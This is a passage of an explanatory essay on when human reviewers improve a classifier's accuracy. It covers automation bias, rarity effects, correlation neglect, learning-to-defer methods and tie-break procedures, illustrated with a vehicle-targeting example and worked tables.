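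The damage is greater when the machine's answer changes what the reviewer notices. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes this problem in breast screening, where software marks parts of an X-ray that may contain a cancer. In earlier experiments by Kunar and colleagues, people found more cancers when the mark was in the right place. But they missed many more when the mark was in the wrong place, or when the software had missed the cancer and drawn no mark.

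Showing a reviewer the machine's label can lead the reviewer to repeat its mistakes, even if the two would have made quite different mistakes separately. Suppose the machine mislabels 100 of 1,000 vehicles, and the reviewer, working alone, would be wrong on 20 of those 100. If seeing the label causes the reviewer to adopt the machine's answer for half of all vehicles, the reviewer is now wrong on 60 of the 100. Measurements of how people's errors differ from a classifier's, such as those by Steyvers and colleagues, come from people who had not seen the classifier's answers, so they show how many errors a reviewer might be able to correct. A reviewer who sees the label first may correct far fewer.

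People may search an image differently when they expect a machine's help, even before it gives an answer. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people who expected software to mark the image after their first look covered less of it on that look than people who expected no help. Kunar still found fewer misses, and no more false alarms, when people searched each image before seeing the marks.

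When Kunar's participants could choose whether to see the software's marks, they asked for them on only 34% of images. The same software may therefore influence people too much when its marks are always shown and too little when people have to ask for them.

### Errors too rare to notice

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Kunar reports an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. For someone reviewing a classifier, the targets are the classifier's errors, so the three conditions correspond to classifiers that are 50%, 90% and 99% accurate.

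Wolfe and Van Wert explain the effect by proposing that when targets are rare, people require more evidence before they report one and also stop searching sooner. Eye-tracking by Rich and colleagues supports the claim that people stop sooner. When targets were rare, people made fewer eye movements and more often failed to look at the target.

Only the second part, stopping the search early, is clearly bad for accuracy. A reviewer of a very accurate machine should require strong evidence before overriding it, and will then miss more errors, as the previous section showed. A rising miss rate can therefore mean that the reviewer has adapted correctly. But a reviewer who stops looking before seeing the whole image has less evidence, which lowers their sensitivity to wrong labels, and no choice of criterion can make up for that.

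As calculated earlier, a fall in this sensitivity from 1.9 to 1 would remove almost all of the accuracy that a reviewer could add to a 90% accurate machine. To add the little that remained, the reviewer would have to notice the fall and become much more cautious about overriding, because keeping the old criterion would lower accuracy.

Most experiments on overrides provide little evidence about very accurate machines, because rare errors take many trials to study. Pharmer and colleagues' aid gave 4 wrong recommendations in the 32 trials that required a turn. A machine with 99% accuracy would need 400 trials to produce 4 errors. Kunar's participants looked at 1,000 images in each condition, but one image in ten contained a cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in real screening. In experiments by Wiczorek and Meyer and by Zhang and colleagues, the aids were wrong between 10% and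 50% of the time. People who see so many errors are likely to stay more alert than people who have reviewed a thousand correct labels in a row.

### Counting shared evidence twice

A reviewer who judges their own accuracy and the machine's realistically may still show correlation neglect, treating evidence they share with the machine as if it were independent.

Suppose the machine is 90% accurate and the reviewer, with a sensitivity of 1.5, is 77.3% accurate alone. The reviewer sees only the machine's label and knows the odds are 9 to 1 that it is right. They therefore override it only when their own evidence is at least 9 times as likely under the other class as under the class the machine chose. This is the best policy if their evidence is independent of the machine's within each class.

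| | Independent evidence | Evidence correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correction rate h | 24% | 6.4% |
| False override rate f | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Ratio h/f (needs 9) | 18 | 7 |
| Change in accuracy | +1.2 points | −0.2 points |

With an evidence correlation of 0.4, the same policy lowers accuracy. The reviewer is just as accurate alone as before, but the shared noise means they rarely have strong evidence against a wrong label. When they do have strong evidence against a label, it is more likely to come from their own noise.

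Correlation neglect and overconfidence can look the same, since both lead reviewers to override on evidence that is too weak. Overconfident reviewers need to learn how often they are wrong. Reviewers who neglect correlation may know that, but they need to learn which information the classifier already uses.

Amin and colleagues give exact thresholds for the pattern described in the previous section, in which the best choice may be the person alone, the person using the machine, or the machine alone. Their model is about estimating a quantity, with accuracy measured by squared error. The precision of a source is 1 divided by the variance of its noise. Let τ₀ be the precision of what the person knows before seeing any evidence, τ_H the precision of the person's evidence and τ_A the precision of the machine's. A person who assumes independence adds the three together to get T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A,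 and weights each source by its share of T. Their average squared error is then

1/T + 2λτ_A/T²,

where λ is the share of the machine's cues that the person also uses. The first term is the error they would have if the evidence really were independent. The second is the cost of the overlap. For comparison, the error is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H) for the person alone and 1/(τ₀ + τ_A) for the machine alone.

Setting these expressions equal to each other gives the thresholds. The machine's help makes the person less accurate when

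τ_A < (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1).

If λ, the share of the machine's cues that the person already uses, is below one half, the right-hand side is negative, so even a weak machine helps. If λ is above one half, a weak machine does harm, because the person counts a lot of old evidence twice and gets little new evidence.

The machine alone is more accurate than the person using it when

τ_A > [τ_H − 2λτ₀ + √((τ_H − 2λτ₀)² + 8λτ_H(τ₀ + τ_H))]/(4λ).

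The table gives the thresholds for a person whose evidence is as precise as their prior knowledge, with both precisions set to 1.

| Overlap λ | Machine's help makes the person less accurate | Person using the machine is best | Machine alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Never | Precision up to 2.56 | Precision above 2.56 |
| 60% | Precision below 0.40 | Precision from 0.40 to 1.21 | Precision above 1.21 |
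| 80% | Precision below 1.20 | Never | Precision above 1.00 |

As the overlap grows, the range in which the two should work together shrinks from both ends. It disappears when λ reaches ½ + τ_H/(2(τ₀ + τ_H)), which is 75% here.

An ideal person in this model would never do worse than the machine, so the machine should sometimes work alone only because people misuse evidence. Amin and colleagues conclude that training, or a display that separates new information from old, could make people useful in more cases. They also suggest training machines to predict what people miss.

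The exact thresholds don't apply to two-class labels, where a small error in weighting often leaves the label unchanged. The model also assumes that the person knows exactly how precise the machine is, which the students with the 90% aid did not. But experiments support the model's basic assumption of correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues cite work by Enke and Zimmermann, among others, in which people combining several sources ignored the overlap between them.

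### Trained reviewers

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 certified airport screeners with 30 students, so it is a better guide to what training changes. Participants had up to 20 seconds to look for a gun or a knife in each greyscale X-ray of a bag. Half of each group had an aid that could report a target and draw a frame around it. These participants could choose how much help the aid gave or turn it off.

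The aid increased the students' sensitivity from 1.15 to 1.49, but the screeners' only from 2.29 to 2.33. This suggests that experts gain less from an aid than novices do. However, with 15 people in each group, the difference between the two gains was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

The aid changed the criterion as well as sensitivity. Without the aid, both groups reported too few targets for a test in which half the bags contained one, and the aid moved both closer to neutral. (The paper's discussion describes the opposite shift, but its figures show more reports of targets.) Converted into rates, the screeners' averages imply that they found about 84% of targets with the aid instead of 76%, while their false alarms rose from about 6% to 9%. Their accuracy rose by roughly 2 percentage points, to 87%, and the students' by about 8, to 76%.

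Both groups could have done much better. The aid never missed a target, so its "no target" message was always right and overriding it could only do harm. The students still overrode it 11.6% of the time and the screeners 3.8%. Neither group could have known at the start that this message was always right, since the researchers told them only that the aid might sometimes fail.

The aid sometimes reported a target in a harmless bag and sometimes framed the wrong object in a bag that contained a target. If these mistakes were equally common, someone who reported a target whenever the aid did would have judged 87.5% of the bags correctly. That is about as accurate as the screeners were with the aid, and far more accurate than the students. If people's evidence was independent of the aid's, the screeners could have reached about 94% accuracy by using the aid ideally, and the students about 89%.

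The screeners accepted 76% of the aid's reports of a target, and the students 58%. Chavaillaz and colleagues note that 76% is very close to the aid's reliability of 75%, and suggest that screeners are better at judging how reliable an aid is. That may be true, but someone can accept about 75% of the reports without being able to tell which ones are correct. The screeners' sensitivity barely changed with the aid, so there is little sign that they could tell its correct reports from its incorrect ones any better than they could already judge the bags without it.

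The experiment was also easier than the real job. Guns and knives are easier for screeners to find than explosives, and half the bags in the experiment contained a target, whereas targets are far rarer at an airport. Rarity affects trained people too. Kunar describes a study in which Evans and colleagues slipped an X-ray known to contain a cancer into a clinic's normal workload, and trained readers missed the cancer 30% of the time.

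Professionals can also misuse a machine's answer. Amin and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances, because the radiologists combined the predictions badly with their own evidence. Kunar reports that marking software has been of little practical benefit in breast screening, despite an estimated cost of more than $400 million a year. One reason she gives is that developers usually test it on sets of images in which cancer is much more common than in a clinic. Similarly, a reviewer who does well on a test set with many wrong labels could do worse when errors are rare.

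## Testing a reviewer and choosing which cases to send

Experiments on students or airport screeners can't show whether a particular reviewer will improve a particular classifier. An organisation has to test the two together, and the test should separate what the reviewer knows from what they do after seeing the machine's label. It has six steps:

1. Choose cases like those the reviewer will face at work, with the same mix of vehicles, weather and machine errors.
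2. Show the reviewer each case without the machine's label, and record their answer and their confidence.
3. Record the machine's label and its confidence.
4. Establish the truth from a source that neither of them used.
5. Count the cases in each of the four cells from the first section, according to who was right.
6. Give the reviewer new cases with the machine's label visible, as it will be at work, and count the shares of wrong and right labels that they override (h and f).

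Overall accuracy comes from the last step alone, so reviewers with very different problems can produce the same figure. Each of these three invented reviewers leaves a 90% accurate machine at exactly 90%.

| Per 1,000 vehicles | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the reviewer right, before seeing any labels | 5 | 70 | 70 |
| Disagreements in which the reviewer felt sure | 4 | 60 | 60 |
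| Of those, reviewer right | 2 | 30 | 50 |
| Corrections with the label visible | 2 | 30 | 5 |
| Spoiled decisions with the label visible | 2 | 30 | 5 |

Reviewer A makes almost all the same mistakes as the machine, so A could raise accuracy by half a percentage point at most and needs a different source of information. Reviewer B knows the right answer in many cases the machine gets wrong, but is no more reliable than a coin toss when sure. Reviewer C also has this knowledge and can tell when to trust it, but mostly follows the machine's label once it is visible. If C overrode the machine whenever they felt sure, accuracy would rise to 94%, so the organisation should change how it presents the label to C.

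The last step needs new cases because the reviewer may remember the old ones. A tester could instead reveal the machine's label right after each unaided answer and record whether the reviewer changes it. But committing to an answer first can change how people respond to a machine, so this method gives reliable values of h and f only if reviewers will also answer first at work.

The records from the first five steps can also be used in the test for private information described earlier. They provide the joint data on the reviewer and the classifier that Peng and colleagues consider necessary for a guaranteed gain.

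### Better machines need larger tests

Only the machine's errors provide evidence about the correction rate h. If the test includes n of them, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96√(h(1 − h)/n).

The margin of error is widest when h is 50%, where it takes 96 machine errors to estimate h to within 10 percentage points. The number of cases needed to find 96 errors grows quickly as the machine improves.

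| Machine's accuracy | Cases needed for 96 errors | Reviewer's time at 30 seconds a case |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 480 | 4 hours |
| 90% | 960 | 8 hours |
| 99% | 9,600 | 80 hours |
| 99.9% | 96,000 | 800 hours |

A margin of error of 10 points may still be too wide. With a 90% accurate machine and a false override rate of 5%, the reviewer breaks even at an h of 45%. A measured h of 50% would not show whether the reviewer helps, because the true value could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

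Showing that accuracy rises is harder still, because the gain shrinks as the machine's errors become rarer. With a 90% accurate machine, the earlier reviewer who has a sensitivity to wrong labels of about 1.9 and always uses the best criterion would need to review about 660 cases for an 80% chance that the 95% confidence interval for the gain excludes zero. With a 99% accurate machine, the same reviewer would need about 76,000 cases, which would take more than 600 hours.

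A test set with more wrong labels would save time, but h would probably come out too high because of the rarity effect described in the previous section. Mixing known errors into the reviewer's normal work at a realistic rate avoids this but doesn't save the reviewer any time. Each new version of the machine may make different errors, so results from the old version may not apply to it.

If several reviewers share the work, the test measures their average performance and may hide one who lowers accuracy. A single reviewer's performance can also change during the day, so a test in the first hour of a shift may be a poor guide to performance in the tenth. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou and Wynn, 2026) points out that fatigue and cognitive biases make human reliability vary over time, while most earlier methods for dividing work between people and machines assume that it is fixed.

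### When nobody learns the truth

If the truth emerged soon after each decision, testing could continue during real work. *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works this way, with the roles reversed. A human proposes a set of possible answers, and an AI system revises it. The user sets separate limits on how often the AI may drop the right answer when the human had it and how often it may fail to add the right answer when the human missed it. The first failure corresponds to a spoiled decision and the second to a missed correction.

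The algorithm adjusts after every case and keeps both failure rates near their limits, whatever the human does. In experiments with simulated medical diagnosis and with people solving visual puzzles, tightening or loosening the limits predictably changed the accuracy of the final answers. But the algorithm has to receive the right answer after every case.

In combat, nobody may ever establish what a vehicle was, and the available evidence depends on the reviewer's decision. An attack may leave wreckage, footage or reports from people nearby, but a vehicle that the reviewer spared usually drives away. So the military may learn about some of the wrong labels that the reviewer accepted, but it rarely learns whether a veto was right.

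You can't tell from records of attacks alone, even perfect ones, whether the reviewer is any good. Suppose the machine labels 1,000 vehicles "military", and 900 of them are. A reviewer with h = 60% and f = 5% vetoes 60 of the wrong labels and 45 of the right ones, which leaves 895 attacks, 40 of them on civilian vehicles. Now suppose the machine is right about 955 of the 1,000 and the reviewer vetoes 105 at random. That also leaves about 895 attacks, 40 of them on civilian vehicles, although this reviewer prevented only about 5 wrongful attacks and the first prevented 60.

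*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) models the same gap. Its agent can pay a fee to learn the correct label from an expert, but if it guesses, it never finds out whether it was right, so it must sometimes pay for a label in order to learn. A military could do something similar by tracking a random sample of vetoed vehicles until it can identify them. Exercises with known vehicles would also provide correct labels, but the vehicles, weather and camouflage may not match those in the field.

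### Sending only the doubtful cases

So far the reviewer has looked at every case and decided when to override the classifier. In selective referral, the classifier decides the cases where its confidence is high, and the reviewer sees and decides only the rest.

As in the earlier example of 200 doubtful vehicles, this can work even if the reviewer is less accurate than the machine overall. Suppose the machine is 90% accurate overall but only 60% accurate on the tenth of vehicles about which it is least sure. Of 1,000 vehicles, a reviewer who is 80% accurate gets 80 of those 100 right instead of 60, so accuracy rises to 92%. The gain is

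q(r − u),

where q is the share of cases referred, r is the reviewer's accuracy on them and u is the machine's. Here it is 0.1 × (0.80 − 0.60), or 2 percentage points.

An organisation should refer more cases only while the reviewer is more accurate than the machine on the additional ones. In this table, the machine is 60% accurate on the tenth of vehicles it is least certain about, 78% on the next tenth, then 88%, then 94%, and higher after that. The reviewer is 80% accurate on every tenth.

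| Share of vehicles referred | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.0% |
| 10% | 92.0% |
| 20% | 92.2% |
| 30% | 91.4% |
| 40% | 90.0% |
| All | 80.0% |

Sending the reviewer 20% of the images instead of 10% adds only 0.2 percentage points to accuracy, and sending 40% cancels the whole gain. If the doubtful images are smoky and the reviewer, like the classifier, is only 60% accurate on them, sending the first 10% adds nothing.

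Selective referral avoids two of the problems in the previous section. Reviewers can work without seeing the machine's label, which keeps them from copying it. The machine is also wrong on 40 of every 100 cases they review, instead of 10, which should help them stay alert.

It is also easier to test. If the reviewer's errors and the machine's are independent within the doubtful tenth, a comparison on about 80 of those vehicles has an 80% chance of showing that the reviewer is more accurate there. The machine has to process about 800 vehicles to find them, but someone has to determine the correct classification for only those 80.

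### Learning which cases to refer

Referring cases only by how uncertain the classifier is ignores how well the reviewer will do on them. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising tumours without pigment. If the reviewing doctor is even worse at this, the model should decide those cases despite its uncertainty. If the doctor is especially good at recognising some other disease, the model should refer possible cases of it even when fairly confident.

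Earlier methods, known as rejection learning, let a model pass on a case for a fixed penalty. Madras and colleagues replaced the penalty with the loss from the human's own decision, and called the result learning to defer. During training, the system minimises

Σ[(1 − s)L_M + sL_H],

where s is 1 if the system refers the case and 0 if it doesn't, L_M is the machine's loss on that case and L_H is the human's. Madras and colleagues show that the two approaches are equivalent if the human's loss is the same on every case. Otherwise, the system should learn to refer a case when the human is likely to do better on it.

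The simplest version that Madras and colleagues describe uses two thresholds on the machine's score. A vehicle system might label vehicles scoring below 20% "civilian" and those above 90% "military", and refer the rest to the reviewer. The thresholds need not be equally far from 50%, because the reviewer may be better at correcting one kind of error. A more flexible version also uses the input, so it can treat two vehicles with the same score differently if the reviewer knows one type and not the other. Madras and colleagues found that deferring made the whole system more accurate or fairer even when the human was inconsistent or biased. However, they simulated the humans because real data on decisions were hard to obtain.

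Training such a system is difficult because a small change in the model usually leaves the number of errors unchanged, so the error count doesn't show the training algorithm which changes are improvements. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived a smoother substitute based on cross-entropy, the usual measure for training classifiers. The substitute is consistent, which roughly means that, with enough data, minimising it also minimises the combined errors of the human and machine. In effect, the method treats "refer" as one more possible answer, which counts as right whenever the expert was right. It learns both the classifier and the referral rule from samples of the expert's decisions.

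Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 deals with practical obstacles. *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?* (2025) notes that systems that learn when to defer to experts need a lot of expert-labelled data and are closely tied to the experts who labelled it, so a referral rule can become outdated when staff change. It proposes a method that doesn't require training on such data. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) tries to limit the cost of consulting experts during training.

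AlphaGalileo's *Optimising Human–AI collaboration to reduce clinical workload and improve cancer diagnostic accuracy* describes a method that researchers at the University of Surrey and Monash University developed for a related problem. Current systems tend to send too many cases to the most accurate experts, who may then burn out and make errors. The method also learns from data in which each expert has judged only some of the cases.

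Mou and Wynn's system uses each expert's recent results to decide whether to refer the next case, so it can adjust when an expert's reliability changes. It adapted better than earlier methods in tests on images, medical diagnosis and hate speech. But it needs to find out soon after each decision whether the expert was right, so it would be hard to use for targets.

A deeper limitation of referral is that it lets one party decide and discards whatever the other knows. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates this with four classes and two features, one seen by the machine and the other by the expert. Suppose vehicles are either tracked or wheeled and either armed or unarmed, and all four combinations are equally common. If the machine sees only whether a vehicle has tracks or wheels, and the reviewer sees only whether it is armed, each can narrow the type down to two and will guess right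 half the time. Referring a case to the reviewer replaces one guess with another that is no more accurate, whereas combining the two observations always gives the right type.

### Each party must be better somewhere

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) prove a necessary condition for complementary performance, in which a reviewer and a machine together are more accurate than either alone. They divide cases into kinds, within which the reviewer and the machine each have a constant error rate, and assume that the pair's error rate on each kind lies between those two rates. The pair can then outperform both only if each is better than the other on at least one kind of case. A reviewer who is no better than the machine on any kind therefore cannot make it more accurate, however the decisions are divided.

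They illustrate this with doctors and an algorithm that grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. Errors are measured in grades, and the two kinds of patient are equally common.

| | Doctor's error | Algorithm's error | Weight on the doctor | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of patient | 1.15 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.44 |
| Second kind of patient | 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.45 |

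Combining the doctor with the algorithm can increase error even when the doctor is better on one kind of patient. In another example from the same paper, the doctor's errors are 1.00 and 0.50 and the algorithm's are 0.35 and 0.65, so each one's average is unchanged and each is still better on one kind. With the same weights, the combined error is 0.53, which is worse than the algorithm alone. The doctor's advantage on the second kind of patient is now too small to offset the error added by the weight the doctor still gets on the first.

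Donahue and colleagues also show that the doctor and the algorithm can complement each other even when both do worse on the same cases. Suppose the doctor's errors on the two kinds of case are 1.48 and 0.02, and the algorithm's are 0.53 and 0.47. Both do worse on the first kind, but the combined error is again 0.45.

Under their assumptions, the gain over the machine is the sum over all kinds of

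p × w × (machine's error − human's error),

where p is how common the kind is and w is the weight on the human. In the referral example, w is 1 for the doubtful tenth and 0 elsewhere, so the gain is 0.1 × (0.40 − 0.20), the same 2 points as before. If w is the same for every kind of case, the sum can't be positive when the machine is better on average. A reviewer who gives the machine equal weight on everything, whatever that weight is, therefore can't help in this model.

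The condition applies when people choose or compromise between two answers. It doesn't apply when they combine evidence, because the pair can then do better than either party alone on the same kind of case. For example, if the machine and the reviewer each see one feature and guess at random between the two types it leaves possible, each is right half the time on every type. Neither is better than the other on any type, but they are always right when they combine the two features.

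Donahue and colleagues also prove that when a pair achieves complementary performance, its error can't be lower than the unaided human's on every kind of case. In the table, the error for the second kind of patient is higher with the algorithm (0.46) than with the doctor alone (0.35). If a reviewer alone is very good at recognising buses, adding the machine could lead to more attacks on buses even as total errors fall, so a test should report errors separately for civilian vehicles such as buses.

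### Asking a second reviewer

An organisation can also ask a second person to decide when the machine and the reviewer disagree. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) study this procedure in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. The reviewer and the machine first judge the case independently, and if they agree, their answer stands.

Suppose the machine is 90% accurate, each human is 80% accurate, and all their errors are independent. The procedure overrides a wrong label only if both humans are right, which happens 64% of the time, and a right label only if both are wrong, which happens 4% of the time. The ratio h/f is 16, well above the 9 needed to break even, so accuracy rises to 92.8%. The first human judges every case and the second judges 26% of them, so each case takes 1.26 human judgments on average. A majority vote of three such humans, with the third voting only to break a tie, would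 be 89.6% accurate and take an average of 2.32 judgments per case.

In this model, the humans can improve on any machine with an accuracy below 16/17, or about 94%. But this depends on the two humans making different mistakes. Suppose the second human copies the first human's answer half the time and otherwise judges independently. Then h rises to 72%, but f triples to 12%, and accuracy falls to 86.4%. The gain disappears once the second human copies the first more than about 22% of the time.

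Berger, Analytis and colleagues applied the procedure to six existing datasets, covering skin cancer, deepfakes, geopolitical forecasts and whether defendants would be arrested again. It was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three humans and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But it was less accurate than the machine alone on all six datasets, because people's answers were too similar to one another. On five of them, people agreed with one another more than with the machine, after allowing for their accuracy.

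These results come from recombining answers that people had already given independently. None of them knew that their answer would break a tie, so a real second reviewer who took more care over disputed cases might do better. Knowing which answer came from the machine could raise or lower the second reviewer's accuracy.

*Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (Kelly, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing which experts to ask. Its statistical model estimates how the experts' judgments correlate with one another and with the classifier's. After each expert's vote, the method updates its predictions of the remaining votes, then selects the expert whose answer should most reduce the uncertainty about the majority view. If two experts almost always agree, there is little reason to ask both. The process stops when the estimated chance of getting the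 majority view wrong falls below a chosen limit.

The method matched the majority view of five radiologists on every chest X-ray after an average of 2.55 votes per image, compared with 3.16 for an earlier method. On colon images with three pathologists, it needed 1.58 votes, compared with 1.82 for the earlier method. When the researchers made images noisier halfway through a test, the method began asking more experts again.

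However, Kelly and colleagues treat the majority view as the truth. If most of the radiologists miss the same abnormality, their answer still counts as correct, so the method saves experts' time without making them more accurate. The method can also decide a case without asking anyone, and the researchers warn that it isn't directly suitable for high-stakes settings that require a human.

### What each arrangement protects

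Each arrangement protects a different one of the three sources of a gain in accuracy. Independent judgment with a tie-break preserves the differences between the reviewer's errors and the machine's, because nobody sees the machine's label before forming an opinion. Reviewing doubtful cases uses the machine's confidence. Allowing overrides only when the reviewer is nearly certain suits a reviewer who occasionally has decisive private information and should otherwise accept the machine's label.

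The table compares the costs for a machine that is 90% accurate and reviewers who are 80% accurate. In the last row, the reviewer is nearly certain that 20 labels are wrong and is right about 18 of them.

| Arrangement | Human judgments per 1,000 vehicles | Time at 30 seconds each | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judgment, then a tie-break | 1,260 | 10.5 hours | 92.8% |
| Review of the least certain tenth | 100 | 50 minutes | 92.0% |
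| Overrides only when nearly certain | 1,000 | 8.3 hours | 91.6% |

Reviewing the doubtful tenth gives by far the largest gain per hour, but it misses the errors the machine makes with high confidence. In this example, 60 of the machine's 100 errors are among the 900 vehicles that nobody reviews. Suppose 20 of those errors are a local type of truck that was missing from the training data, and the machine labels them "military" with 99% confidence. The system would never refer them, so even an excellent reviewer could not correct them. If people did review all 20, two independent reviewers who each recognise the truck 80% of the time would correct about 13 through the tie-break procedure, and a single reviewer who knows the truck well could override all 20.

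An organisation can look for such failures by checking a random sample of the confident cases. A sample of 45 would contain about 3 machine errors. Someone has to establish the correct labels for these vehicles without relying on the reviewer's opinion, because a reviewer who is 80% accurate would disagree with about 8 of the 42 right labels as well as 2 or 3 of the wrong ones.

The tie-break procedure is the slowest because about a quarter of cases wait for a second person, and a vehicle may move in the meantime. It also can't correct an error that the machine and the first reviewer share, since the second reviewer sees only the cases where they disagree. If wrongful attacks are much worse than lost valid ones, the organisation can raise the machine's threshold so that it labels fewer vehicles "military". At the extreme, the machine always answers "civilian", and a vehicle counts as military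 only if both humans independently say so.

Reserving overrides for near-certainty takes almost as long, because the reviewer still has to look at everything. It fails when the reviewer's certainty isn't reliable enough for the machine's accuracy. The reviewer in the table corrects 18% of wrong labels and makes 0.22% of right ones wrong, a ratio of 81. That is more than enough for a 90% accurate machine, but a 99% accurate one requires a ratio of 99, so the same overrides would lower its accuracy slightly. Even if 99% of a reviewer's certain overrides were right, that would fall short of the earlier guarantee. Confirming that 99% would take hundreds of such overrides, and the reviewer here makes 20 per 1,000 vehicles.
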